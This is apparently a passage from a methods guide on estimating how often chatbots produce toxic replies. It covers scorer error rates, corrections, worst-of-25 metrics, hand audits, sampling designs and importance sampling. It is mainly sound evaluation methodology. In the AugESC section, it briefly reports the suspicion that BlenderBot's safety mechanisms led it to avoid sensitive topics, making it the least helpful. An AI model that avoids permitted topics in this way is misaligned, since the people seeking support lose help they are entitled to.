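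All the figures for the general communities depend on very few posts. The 95% interval around the human rate of 1.8% runs from 0.7% to 3.7%. The seven false flags are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 3.8%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 5.2% down to 0.9%. Recall is even less certain because it is estimated from only seven toxic posts, of which the judge found five. If the judge's true recall were 29%, which seven posts are too few to rule out, the corrected rate would be 9.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are wide, but the lower bounds of the odds ratios are all well above one, so the conclusion that the conflict communities are more toxic is safe.

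Pooling the two samples to get firmer error rates would give a false-positive rate of 32 out of 654, or 4.9%. This is higher than the general communities' flag rate of 4.4%, so their corrected toxicity rate would be negative.

### When the correction makes things worse

Correcting flags with a single set of error rates can also enlarge a false result. When Yue and Vance applied the textbook correction to Haiku's flags in their study of second-person address, the false rise in toxicity with reply depth grew from 0.93 to 2.02 percentage points per level.

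Haiku's recall was 65% and its false-positive rate was 19%. The correction for these errors subtracts 19 points from the flag rate at every depth, which leaves the slope unchanged, then divides by 0.46, the difference between the two rates, which more than doubles the slope. This would be right if Haiku's error rates were the same at every depth, because constant error rates only flatten a trend. But Haiku made more false flags deeper in the threads, where people say "you" more often, and the correction counted those extra flags as real toxicity.

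Good overall agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Yue and Vance prove that a scorer could flag as many comments as the crowd does, have a kappa of 0.9 (far higher than any of their models reached), and still produce a slope anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points.

Comparisons between chatbots have the same weakness. Reusing a judge's error rates from one chatbot on another assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. The assumption would fail if the second chatbot were blunter and the judge wrongly flagged a larger share of its harmless replies.

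In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) compare this assumption with an alternative. The usual correction assumes that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in both collections, and that harmless texts do too. The alternative assumes that the same share of texts at each score is toxic in both collections. Suppose a new version of the chatbot in the example draws twice as many flags, 2,178 per 100,000 replies. The number of toxic replies has then risen from 100 to about 1,320 under the usual assumption, but to about 190 under the alternative. If the new version is merely blunter, the true number may still be 100.

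Wu and Resnick tie the choice between the two assumptions to how the labels are produced. The usual assumption makes more sense if writers first decide to be abusive and then choose their words. The alternative fits better when readers look at the words and then decide whether they are toxic, which is closer to how raters judge a chatbot's replies. The alternative can still fail when different kinds of text get the same score. If blunt reviews and veiled insults both score 0.6, and the new version writes more of the reviews, a smaller share of its replies at 0.6 will be toxic. The choice of assumption matters less when the scorer is more accurate.

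One study scored comments on news topics from throughout 2022 with Perspective and used crowd labels of comments from August 2021 to estimate the share that were toxic. The estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate would barely change estimates this large, but for a chatbot that is toxic once in a thousand replies, it would shift the estimate by about as much as the true rate.

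### Per reply, per conversation, or the worst of 25

Some papers report how often a chatbot produces at least one flagged reply in a conversation, or in several attempts at the same prompt. Each additional reply is another chance for a false flag. If the false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 25 harmless replies is 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). The table shows this effect for the chatbot and scorer from the start of this section.

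| Unit | Contains a toxic reply | Contains a flagged reply | Would contain one if the chatbot were never toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Conversation with 10 replies | 1.0% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 25 replies | 2.5% | 23.9% | 22.2% |
| 100 replies | 9.5% | 66.5% | 63.4% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because replies to one prompt share a subject. If the scorer wrongly flagged every reply to 1% of the prompts and no replies to the rest, only 1% of the prompts would have a false flag. With 25 replies per prompt, the true share of prompts with at least one false flag probably lies between 1% and 22%, and a researcher can't work it out from the false-positive rate alone.

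*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known measures of this type. Each language model continued each prompt 25 times, using up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scored the results. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. The table gives both for GPT-2.

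| Prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

The 48% is the share of harmless prompts that led GPT-2 to write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so the share of its continuations that are toxic can be much lower. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, and about 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one such continuation in 25 attempts. The 48% is lower, probably because some prompts are much riskier than others. For 1,225 prompts, each of the five unmodified models in the 2020 study produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Comparing the 2020 and 2026 results is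 rough because Perspective changed between the two studies.

The expected maximum toxicity score rises with the number of attempts, even though the model stays the same. Without a prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum is 0.44 for 25 attempts and 0.65 for 100. Taking the maximum also tends to select scores that are mistakenly high. If a chatbot reviews a business plan 25 times, and one fair but harsh review scores 0.6 while the other 24 score lower, the recorded result is 0.6.

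Results with different numbers of attempts per prompt can't be compared directly. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, a harmless model would get a toxicity probability of about 10% with 10 attempts, 5% with 5 and 3% with 3. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, uses 10 continuations per prompt, and Saglam and Kalogerias use 3. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page notes that the HELM benchmark uses 5, so its results aren't directly comparable with the original measures.

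This may affect a comparison within the original paper. According to the text, Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, a slow method for steering a model away from toxic text, but the table's caption lists 25 for every method. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, at 17%, ahead of further training on non-toxic text at 23%. If the 17% comes from 10 attempts, PPLM's lead could be due to having fewer chances to produce toxic text.

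Worst-of-25 measures help show whether a model can produce abuse from an innocent prompt, but they are a poor guide to how often users will see it. *GLaM* (2021) reports that even for prompts with low toxicity, at least one of 25 continuations from a large language model was very likely to be toxic by Perspective's scores. It also reports that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. But a scorer with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about one suggestion in 100 from a model that was never toxic.

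### How the flags changed as models became less toxic

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) showed what happens to flags when developers succeed in making a model less toxic. The DeepMind researchers tried three remedies, alone and combined, on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, and the strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They filtered its output with a second classifier, drawing up to four continuations and keeping the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They also applied PPLM.

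By the measures from RealToxicityPrompts, the remedies were very effective. To check this, the researchers showed people 300 continuations from each version, along with the prompts. At least three raters judged whether each continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. High scores had become so rare that the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. The table compares the automatic results with the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means both put the texts in the same order and 0 means no relation.

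| Version | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Training data and output filtered | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

People agreed that the modified models were less toxic on average, so the remedies had a real effect. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than their scores indicated, and the gap grew as the remedies became stronger. With the strongest remedies, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. The last row shows that the correlation doesn't fall steadily, and the model version in that row had only three texts in the highest score range.

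Within that range, Perspective's scores also became less useful for ranking. For toxic prompts, the correlation fell from 0.65 in the unmodified model to 0.13 in the model trained on data filtered at 0.05. For non-toxic prompts, it fell from −0.11 to −0.33.

Mentions of gay people made up a larger share of the flags after the training data was filtered. In the unmodified model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those flagged (scoring above 0.5). After the strictest filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Base rates can account for such a rise. If 41 of 1,000 flagged texts contain "gay", and a remedy removes 90% of the other texts but none of these, the share containing "gay" rises to 30%. The filtering might also have changed what the model wrote about gay people, since it removed much harmless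 text about them along with the abuse.

To estimate how many of these flags were wrong, one author read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Between a third and two thirds of the flags were therefore wrong, depending on how the unclear ones are counted. The estimate is rough, because it relies on one person's judgment and a sample of 50 leaves a margin of about 13 points either way on each share. The statement that most high-scoring texts were false positives comes from the larger study with several raters, not from these 50.

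The scorer could also distort a comparison between groups. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English as prompts. After the strictest data filtering, the scorer flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned English prompts. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each group and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

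Some false flags arose simply from cutting every continuation off after 20 tokens. This could split a word so that only "ass" remained, which Perspective might treat as an insult. For the human ratings, the researchers allowed up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. Perspective's scores tended to match people's ratings better on longer texts.

The 2020 paper already contained a hint of the problem. Three of its authors judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts. In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias cited the 88% figure to justify a threshold of 0.5 for text written by language models, although the 80% figure is the relevant one because it was measured on such text.

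Later findings mostly fit the same pattern. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants found only about half of the comments in Perspective's highest score range toxic. In the Reddit study, a much newer judge was wrong about 7 of its 12 flags where toxicity was rare. Two results from the previous section don't fit. Annotators confirmed 86 of 100 flagged podcast passages, and 91% of Perspective's flags on messages to the chatbot Vicuna were correct. But people had produced those texts, and nobody had removed the obvious abuse beforehand.

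Surana and colleagues steered GPT-2 with DExperts, a newer detoxification method that raises the probability of words that are likely under a model trained on non-toxic comments and lowers that of words that are likely under one trained on toxic comments. Perspective then flagged none of the continuations in their test on RealToxicityPrompts, but 1.5% of those in a test with prompts about 13 minority groups. They interpret the difference as a weakness against subtle hate speech. It could also come from Perspective reacting to the names of the groups, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

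## Checking flagged and unflagged outputs by hand

A researcher can estimate the scorer's precision on the chatbot's own output by reading a random sample of flagged replies. Suppose a scorer flags 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies, and people read 200 of the flagged ones and find 12 toxic. Precision is then about 6%, so about 60 of the 1,000 flagged replies are toxic. This estimate avoids the weak point of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is its dependence on error rates measured on other text.

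But the 200 replies contain no information about toxic replies that the scorer missed. If the chatbot had also written 500 courteous insults that scored close to zero, the researcher would have read the same replies and reached the same estimate. The hand check behind WildChat's threshold had this gap too, since it covered only text that one of the two tools had flagged. To estimate a toxicity rate, the researcher also needs a sample of the replies that the scorer did not flag.

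### Replies that the scorer did not flag

Suppose people also read 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find none toxic. The best estimate for the whole group is zero, but some of the unread replies could still be toxic. If a share *p* of the group were toxic, the chance of finding none in *n* replies would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. With 1,000 replies read, the upper 95% bound is about 0.3%, or 297 toxic replies in the group.

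When the count is above zero, the researcher can use an exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval. For the flagged replies, its lower limit is the precision at which 12 or more toxic replies in 200 would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the precision at which 12 or fewer would. These limits are 3.1% and 10.2%. (They are slightly too wide here, because the sample includes a fifth of all the flagged replies.)

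| | Replies | Read | Toxic | Estimated toxic replies | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 12 | 60 | 31 to 102 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 297 |

The unflagged replies account for about four fifths of the uncertainty, even though people read five times as many of them. The estimated toxicity rate is 0.06%, but 357 toxic replies, or 0.36%, would also fit the results. In that case the scorer's recall would be only 17%.

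Further checking by hand should therefore go mostly to the unflagged replies. Reading the other 800 flagged replies would show exactly how many toxic replies the scorer caught, but the upper bound on the number it missed would stay at 297. If people instead read 800 more unflagged replies and again found none toxic, that bound would fall to 165.

Finding one toxic reply among the unflagged replies would have raised the estimate from 60 to 159, because each toxic reply found there counts as 99. Each one found among the flagged replies counts as five, because people read one in five of those.

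### Reading more where toxicity is likely

The scores can help the researcher decide which unflagged replies to read. Suppose 9,000 of them score just below the threshold and 90,000 score lower, and that 1% of the first group and 0.01% of the second are toxic. That makes 90 and 9 toxic replies. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain one toxic reply on average, and the estimated total would have a standard error of 99, as large as the true total. Reading 500 replies from each group lowers the standard error to 57. Matching that with plain random sampling would require reading about 3,000 replies.

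Yue and Vance's general rule is to read each text with a probability proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its estimated probability of being toxic. A reply with a 1% probability of being toxic should then be about ten times as likely to be sampled as one with a 0.01% probability. The even split gives this ratio, because people read one in 18 replies near the threshold and one in 180 of the rest.

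Because the bands have different reading rates, the researcher has to weight the results:

estimated toxic replies = sum over bands of (replies in the band / replies read) × toxic replies found.

Here is a possible outcome, with the flagged replies as the top band.

| Score band | Replies | Read | Toxic | Each stands for | Estimated toxic replies | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 12 | 5 | 60 | 31 to 102 |
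| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 500 | 5 | 18 | 90 | 29 to 209 |
| Low | 90,000 | 500 | 0 | 180 | 0 | 0 to 540 |

The estimate is 150 toxic replies, a rate of 0.15%. The usual error formula gives an interval from 65 to 235, but this is too narrow. The formula assumes the low band contains no toxic replies because nobody found any there.

A safer method adds up exact upper limits for the bands. With three bands, each limit must hold with 98.3% confidence, so that the three chances of error add up to 5%. The total could be as high as about 1,060. The same method gives about 467 for the simpler design with 1,000 random unflagged replies. Sampling by score band therefore lowers the typical error but raises this upper limit, because people read fewer of the low-scoring replies. The researcher has to judge how likely the scorer is to give toxic text a low score. Perspective gave low scores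 to most of the polite but harmful sentences that Piedras and colleagues wrote, so the low band needs a substantial sample whenever polite abuse is a concern.

A researcher can also give every text its own chance of selection instead of using bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does this to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of selection grows with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero. An LLM labels the sample, people check a random part of it, and each item counts in the estimate in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples weighted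 by views alone.

Weighting the sample too heavily toward high scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with invented data where 0.5% of items broke the policy, weighting by the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but weighting by the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With the fourth power, violations with low scores rarely enter the sample, and each one that does counts for a huge number of others.

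A worse scorer makes this method less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the simulated scores, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Applying a threshold to the degraded scores would have changed the flag rate.

### Hand checks of 124,757 GitHub conversations

Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) checked both kinds of error on real text in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. They collected 124,757 discussions from 340 software projects and used Ministral, a small open language model, to classify each one. The model labeled 805 of them as toxic.

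They could not read all the conversations, so they trained a second program to pick out those that Ministral had probably mislabelled. Along with its verdict, Ministral rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as hostility towards people, hostility towards code or decisions, and escalation. They used 898 human-labelled conversations to teach the program which combinations of ratings went with wrong verdicts. In tests on those conversations, it found 69% of the errors by selecting 9% of the conversations. The simpler method of using Ministral's stated confidence found at most 14% of the errors, and using disagreement with another language model found only 5%.

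The program selected 1,874 conversations from the full collection. Two of the researchers read them in about 16 hours of work and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. This raised the number of toxic conversations to 946, or 0.76%.

The researchers then randomly sampled conversations that the program had passed as probably correct. Of 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic (0.083%, 95% interval 0.023% to 0.213%). Of 200 that it had labelled toxic, 7 were not (3.5%, 95% interval 1.42% to 7.07%).

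The 3.5% that the paper calls a false-positive rate is the share of toxic labels that are wrong, so it corresponds to a precision of 96.5%. The real false-positive rate is far lower. The paper's estimate that 129 errors remain among the unreviewed conversations implies that Ministral labelled about 780 of them toxic. If 3.5% of those labels are wrong, there are about 27 false positives among some 122,000 non-toxic conversations, or 0.02%. Putting 3.5% into the Rogan-Gladen formula as the false-positive rate would give a negative toxicity rate, because Ministral flagged only 0.65% of the conversations.

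The other 102 estimated errors are toxic conversations that Ministral missed. Adding these and subtracting the 27 false positives raises the total from 946 to about 1,021, or 0.82% of all conversations. The estimate of 102 is based on four conversations, and its interval runs from 28 to 260. The final labels could therefore include from 78% to 97% of the toxic conversations.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that their program sent most of Ministral's errors to the human readers. The best estimate supports this, since the readers corrected 169 of about 298 errors, or 57%. But if the number of missed toxic conversations is near the top of its interval, the readers saw well under half of the errors.

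Several of the seven conversations wrongly called toxic contained critical language. Three had comments rejecting someone's suggestion, and two had a user's impatience about an unresolved bug. One of the other two included name-calling, so another team of readers might have agreed that it was toxic.

The researchers also ran ToxiShield, a recent toxicity detector for software projects, on the 5,000 sampled conversations. The published scores imply that it flagged about 720, only about 9% of them correctly. It often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording. The test favors Ministral over ToxiShield, because the sample excluded conversations that Ministral had probably misclassified. But that can't explain the roughly 650 false flags, most of which must be on conversations that both Ministral and the readers considered harmless.

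### Combining machine labels with human ones

The estimates so far use machine scores only to decide what people read. Other methods also use them in the estimate itself. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a random sample of all the replies. The researcher then adjusts the result according to whether the sample happened to contain too many flags or too few:

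toxicity rate = share toxic in the sample + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample).

The original method sets λ to 1, which works badly when most flags are wrong. Suppose people read 2,000 replies and find two toxic, a rate of 0.1%. By chance, the classifier flags 1.3% of this sample, compared with 1% of all replies. The estimate is then 0.1% − 0.3%, or −0.2%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimize the estimate's variance. If 6% of flagged replies are toxic and very few unflagged ones are, λ is about 0.06 and the estimate is 0.08%.

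When toxicity is rare, the best λ reduces the variance of the estimate by roughly the scorer's recall times its precision. A scorer with 90% precision and 80% recall would cut the variance by 72% and make the interval about half as wide. But a scorer with 6% precision would narrow the interval by only about 3%, even if it caught every toxic reply. For rare toxicity, choosing which replies to read therefore helps far more than adding an imprecise scorer's flags to a random sample.

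Design-based supervised learning allows both. Egami, Hinck and colleagues proposed it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). A model first predicts the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> that each reply is toxic. People then read a sample in which each reply has a known chance π<sub>*i*</sub> of selection, and give it a label *y*<sub>*i*</sub> of 1 if it is toxic and 0 if not. The estimate is

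estimated toxic replies = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> over all replies + Σ (*y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)/π<sub>*i*</sub> over the replies read.

A reply near the threshold might have a predicted probability of 1% and a one in 18 chance of selection. If it is selected and readers find it toxic, it adds 0.99 × 18, or about 17.8, to the estimate. If they don't, it subtracts about 0.2. On average, these corrections cancel the model's errors, even if its predictions are bad, as long as the researcher knows the chances of selection and doesn't fit the predictions to the same labels. If all replies in a band have the same predicted probability, the formula gives the same result as the weighted estimate in the previous table.

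In tests on 18 text classification tasks with labels from language models, the method had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The collection of text must be complete from the start, so the method suits a fixed set of chatbot replies, but a new version of the chatbot would need new human labels.

Yue and Vance compared methods of this kind with their own, Threadsafe, which chooses comments in four waves and updates its predictions after each wave. Every comment in their collections already had a human label, so they could simulate collecting a few labels and check the result against the true value. They ran 500 simulations for each combination of method, number of labels, scorer and collection. "Coverage" in the table is the share of 95% intervals, each computed with 250 human labels, that contained the true value.

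| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Width of Threadsafe's intervals relative to this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | 1 |
| Active inference | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Stratified sampling | 93.1% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Random sample, human labels only | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |

Active inference mostly selects comments the scorer is unsure about. The widths come from simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 labels. Design-based supervised learning used the same predictions as Threadsafe but sampled comments uniformly at random, so the difference between them comes from the choice of comments to read.

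The table overstates how much Threadsafe would improve estimates of a toxicity rate. Threadsafe mainly estimates slopes, such as the change in toxicity with each level of reply. Some slopes depend heavily on a few comments in short threads that a random sample rarely includes, whereas every reply counts equally in a toxicity rate. Threadsafe's intervals for the overall rate, a secondary target, had about the right coverage, 95.0% on average and at least 92.2% in every combination.

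Toxicity was also far more common in these simulations than in a modern assistant's replies. Between 7.5% and 43% of the texts had the relevant label. At a toxicity rate of 0.1%, most random samples of 250 replies would contain no toxic replies. A standard interval based on human labels alone would then have zero width, so a researcher would need the rule of three or a much larger sample.

Ordinary intervals become unreliable if a researcher stops reading outputs as soon as the result looks good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals remain valid whenever the researcher stops. In a test on news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and an interval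 that wide would be useless for a chatbot that is toxic once in a thousand replies.

### A protocol for the readers

These calculations assume that the human labels are right. When toxicity is rare, readers' false positives can distort an estimate just as a scorer's can. If readers wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless replies toxic, they add 99 nonexistent toxic replies to the estimate for the 99,000 unflagged ones. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how people read the replies as well as on how many they read.

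Reviewers first need a written definition of toxicity that says how to treat criticism. Rahman and colleagues distinguish language directed at people from strongly negative language about code, and state that harsh technical criticism can be non-toxic if it stays professional. The exact wording also matters. Pinterest's reviewers rarely find that the labelling model has flagged something plainly harmless. According to Dobi and colleagues, the false positives are typically borderline, so a small change in the policy's wording could turn many of them into correct flags.

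Readers should not see the score or know whether the scorer flagged the reply. Shuffling flagged and unflagged replies into one pile is the simplest way to do this. In the GitHub study, readers saw Ministral's verdict and explanation for both the selected conversations and the random sample. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on 500 conversations from the random sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.978, compared with 0.78 on 200 of the selected ones. The selected conversations were harder, which explains at least part of the difference. But seeing the same verdict may also have led both readers to agree with it, in which case the counts of 4 missed conversations and 7 wrong flags are probably too low.

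The readers should also see the preceding turns, since the user may have asked for a merciless review. If the scorer was given only the reply, it may disagree with the readers because it lacked this context, so the researcher should state what text the scorer and the readers were each given.

At least two people should read each reply independently. Comparing their verdicts shows how much the result depends on the reader, and they can settle disagreements through discussion. If the budget allows only one reader for most replies, a second should read every reply that the first calls toxic and a random sample of the others. Checking only the toxic verdicts would correct false positives but not misses, which would bias the rate downwards.

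Yue and Vance measured how much wider the intervals become with fewer raters. Compared with using a fixed label from all the raters, the intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one randomly chosen rater per comment and 1.16 times as wide with the majority of three. When two more raters joined only if the first three disagreed, the intervals were 1.07 times as wide, with an average of 3.6 raters per comment. Rating each comment once takes the fewest ratings to reach a given width, because the ratings needed for three-person majorities would cover three times as many comments. But single ratings estimate the average share of people who object, which in the earlier example of "This proof is worthless" was about ten times the rate by majority vote.

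Readers also need a category for unclear cases. Suppose they call 12 of the 200 flagged replies toxic and 10 unclear. Precision is then between 6% and 11%, and the scorer flagged between 60 and 110 toxic replies. Forcing readers to answer yes or no would hide this range. A third of the 50 flagged texts that Welbl and colleagues checked were unclear, so the range can be wide.

Finally, the researcher should publish examples of toxic, harmless and unclear replies, with the number of replies in each category. Someone who would classify the café reply differently could then estimate how much that would change the result.

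### Sensitive topics in AugESC

*AugESC*, the collection of generated emotional support conversations, shows what can happen when the definition is too broad. The paper compares it with human-written conversations and three other generated sets. Three college students rated the "unsafety" of each conversation in a sample of 60 from each of the five sets, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source of the conversations | Average unsafety |
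|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.13 |
| *AugESC* | 0.14 |
| Two GPT-J models talking to each other | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 without further training | 0.16 |
| Two BlenderBot models talking to each other | 0.03 |

The researchers then read the conversations with scores above zero. All the scores were 1, the mildest level, and all the conversations concerned potentially sensitive topics, such as someone's experiences with alcohol. If every such rating was a 1, the average of 0.14 for *AugESC* means about 25 of its 180 ratings were above zero.

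The students had followed their instructions. The definition of unsafe content covered toxic language, sensitive topics and immoral suggestions, so a conversation about drinking could qualify even if it contained no rude words. These ratings are false positives only if someone uses them to measure toxicity. A separate question about toxic language would have prevented the confusion. The broad definition may also explain BlenderBot's low score, since the researchers suspect that its safety mechanisms made it avoid sensitive topics. Its conversations were also rated the least helpful.

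The study followed part of the protocol above. Three people rated each conversation as a whole instead of rating isolated replies. But their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 for unsafety. The researchers who read the conversations afterwards knew which ones had raised concerns, and they did not publish a count or the conversations.

The result also gives little information about how rare toxicity is in the full collection. Even if none of the 60 sampled *AugESC* conversations was toxic, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5%, or about 3,250 of the 65,000 conversations. Perspective scored every utterance, but the paper reports only the averages. The researchers could have narrowed the range by reading the highest-scoring utterances and a random sample of the rest.

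### Developers' reviews of their own flags

AI companies also read flagged outputs before they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card describing the system and its tests, reports that the model did 1.17 percentage points worse than the previous version on an automated test of text safety. It adds that people reviewed the flagged content and found the losses "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* contains the same sentence word for word.

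This is useful evidence that the automated test produces false positives, but the sentence combines false positives, where the model did nothing wrong, with violations that are "not egregious" but are still violations. It would be true if 90% of the flags were false positives and 10% were mild violations, or if the percentages were reversed. Readers also can't tell whether the 1.17 points reflect more violations or more false flags. Counts of false positives, mild violations and serious violations for both versions would show which.

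OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, where higher scores are better. OpenAI traced this score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Fulfilling such requests doesn't violate its policies, but the grader had apparently treated the translated words as the model's own. A person who read only the reply could make the same mistake. Other developers can check their own tests for translations and quotations.

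According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI built its challenging tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't show how often users see abuse in average traffic. OpenAI estimates violations in ordinary use separately. Using conversations with an earlier model, it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without its other safeguards, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

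If the estimate comes directly from an automatic grader's verdicts, a false-positive rate of 0.05% could account for all of these violations. People could check this by reading 200 randomly chosen outputs that the grader marked as harassment. If only 20 were real violations, the rate of violations that the grader catches would be closer to one in 21,000. To look for violations that the grader misses, they would also have to read outputs that it passed. Even if they found no violations in 6,400 of those, the rate of missed violations could still be as high as about one in 2,100 by the rule of three, which is the same as the rate the grader originally reported.

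## Estimating outputs too rare for ordinary sampling

If a chatbot gives toxic replies with probability *p*, a random sample of *n* replies contains *np* toxic ones on average, and the count typically varies by about √(*np*) from sample to sample. The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about √(*np*)/*np*, or 1/√(*np*). Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 toxic replies, so the rarer they are, the more replies the researcher has to generate and score. The last column of the table comes from the rule of three.

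| Probability of a toxic reply | Replies needed for a 10% error | Replies needed for a 95% chance of at least one toxic reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million |

Several research groups have adapted methods from physics and statistics that need fewer samples. Most of these methods concentrate on text that is likely to show the behaviour, then correct the estimate for the resulting bias. Human readers can do something similar by checking more of the high-scoring replies and weighting the results.

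### Rare prompts and rare replies

A toxicity rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries a risk of one in 100,000. It could also mean that one prompt in 100,000 always gets a toxic reply and the others never do. The toxicity rate is an average over prompts:

toxicity rate = sum over prompts of (the prompt's share of all messages × the chance of a toxic reply to it).

A researcher can look for rare prompts or for rare replies to one prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare inputs to models that always choose the most probable next token, so only the input is random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead fix a prompt and estimate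 how often a random reply to it shows some behaviour.

A toxicity rate is an average over many prompts, so even a precise estimate for one prompt is not enough to determine it. When Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase harmful requests, the new wording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To find the toxicity rate of a chatbot that reviews business plans, a researcher would need estimates for a random sample of real plans, and a single plan with an unusually high chance of a toxic reply could account for most of the average.

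### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a second model, called the proposal, that gives the rare output more often. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain prompt with "Get lost" with a probability of 0.00001, while the proposal does so with a probability of 0.02. The researcher draws 1,000 replies from the proposal, and about 20 of them are "Get lost". Each of these hits gets a weight equal to its probability under the chatbot divided by its probability under the proposal, which is 0.00001/0.02, or 0.0005. The researcher then adds up the weights of the hits and divides by the number of draws:

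20 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.00001.

With 20 hits, the relative error is about 22%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2 million replies to produce as many.

In general, if *P*(*x*) is the probability of reply *x* under the chatbot and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from *n* draws is

estimated probability = (1/*n*) × sum over the hits of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

This calculation is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every token, and the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every toxic reply that the chatbot can.

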